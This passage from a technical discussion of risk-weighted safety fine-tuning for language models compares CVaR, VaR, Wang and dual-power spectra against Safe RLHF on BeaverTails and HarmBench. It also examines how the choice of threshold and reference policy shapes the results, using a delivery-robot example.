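| "Wang", λ = 0.7 | 96% | 24.7% | 25.5% |
| Dual power, ν = 2 | 94% | 34.2% | 28.9% |
| Equal weights | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| VaR at 0.1 | 88% | 39.6% | 31.8% |
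| Safe RLHF, for comparison | 93% | | |

All of these models are far safer than the reference, which gave safe responses 55% of the time. Compared with Safe RLHF, CVaR weighting cuts unsafe responses from 7% to 3%, but the models with equal weights and VaR are slightly less safe on average, with wide variation between the three training runs. The paper's statement that its models are consistently safer doesn't hold for these two.

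The BeaverTails result also relies on the harm model used in training, so it may partly reflect that model's errors. On HarmBench, a more independent test, dual power with ν = 3 has the clearest advantage, while the difference between wins and losses for CVaR is smaller than the variation between runs. Both tests count responses without measuring how severe the worst ones are.

The "Wang" row is not evidence about the Wang transform, because the weight printed in the paper is not the transform's slope. When rescaled to a total of 1, that weight never exceeds 1.45, whereas the true Wang spectrum has no upper limit.

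For every spectrum, the matching spectral measure improved over the reference, so the gain exceeded the loss in practice. This doesn't establish dominance, because some quantiles could still have become worse. The usual trade-off remains in the comparison with Safe RLHF, where the CVaR-weighted model has a better CVaR but higher average harm and a lower win rate on helpfulness.

#### The choices that remain

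A designer using this method still has to choose a spectrum, a threshold κ and a reference policy. Choosing the spectrum raises the same questions as before. CVaR weighting still needs an alpha, which the paper sets at 0.1 in terms of returns. The threshold κ is in the units of the harm model, so a value of 10 has no obvious meaning to a user or a regulator.

The reference policy matters at least as much, because improving on a model that is unsafe 45% of the time is a low standard. If the designer required full dominance for the delivery robot, the choice of reference could determine the outcome by itself. Using the slow route as the reference would rule out any policy that could return less than 80, which is a worst-case rule. If the reference were the short route, the robot could not switch to the slow one, because it would earn 20 less on ordinary trips.

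Chittepu and colleagues avoid this second problem by comparing only harm. The slow route has no crashes or delays, so it dominates the short route on harm, and its lower income reduces only the reward. The designer then has to decide what counts as harm and how to score it.

A reference policy can be easier to agree on than a value of alpha. A delivery company might require its robot to do at least as well as its human couriers did last year at every quantile of harm. Its customers and regulator could understand that standard without knowing what a quantile is. Checking the rarest harms would require long records for both the robot and the couriers.
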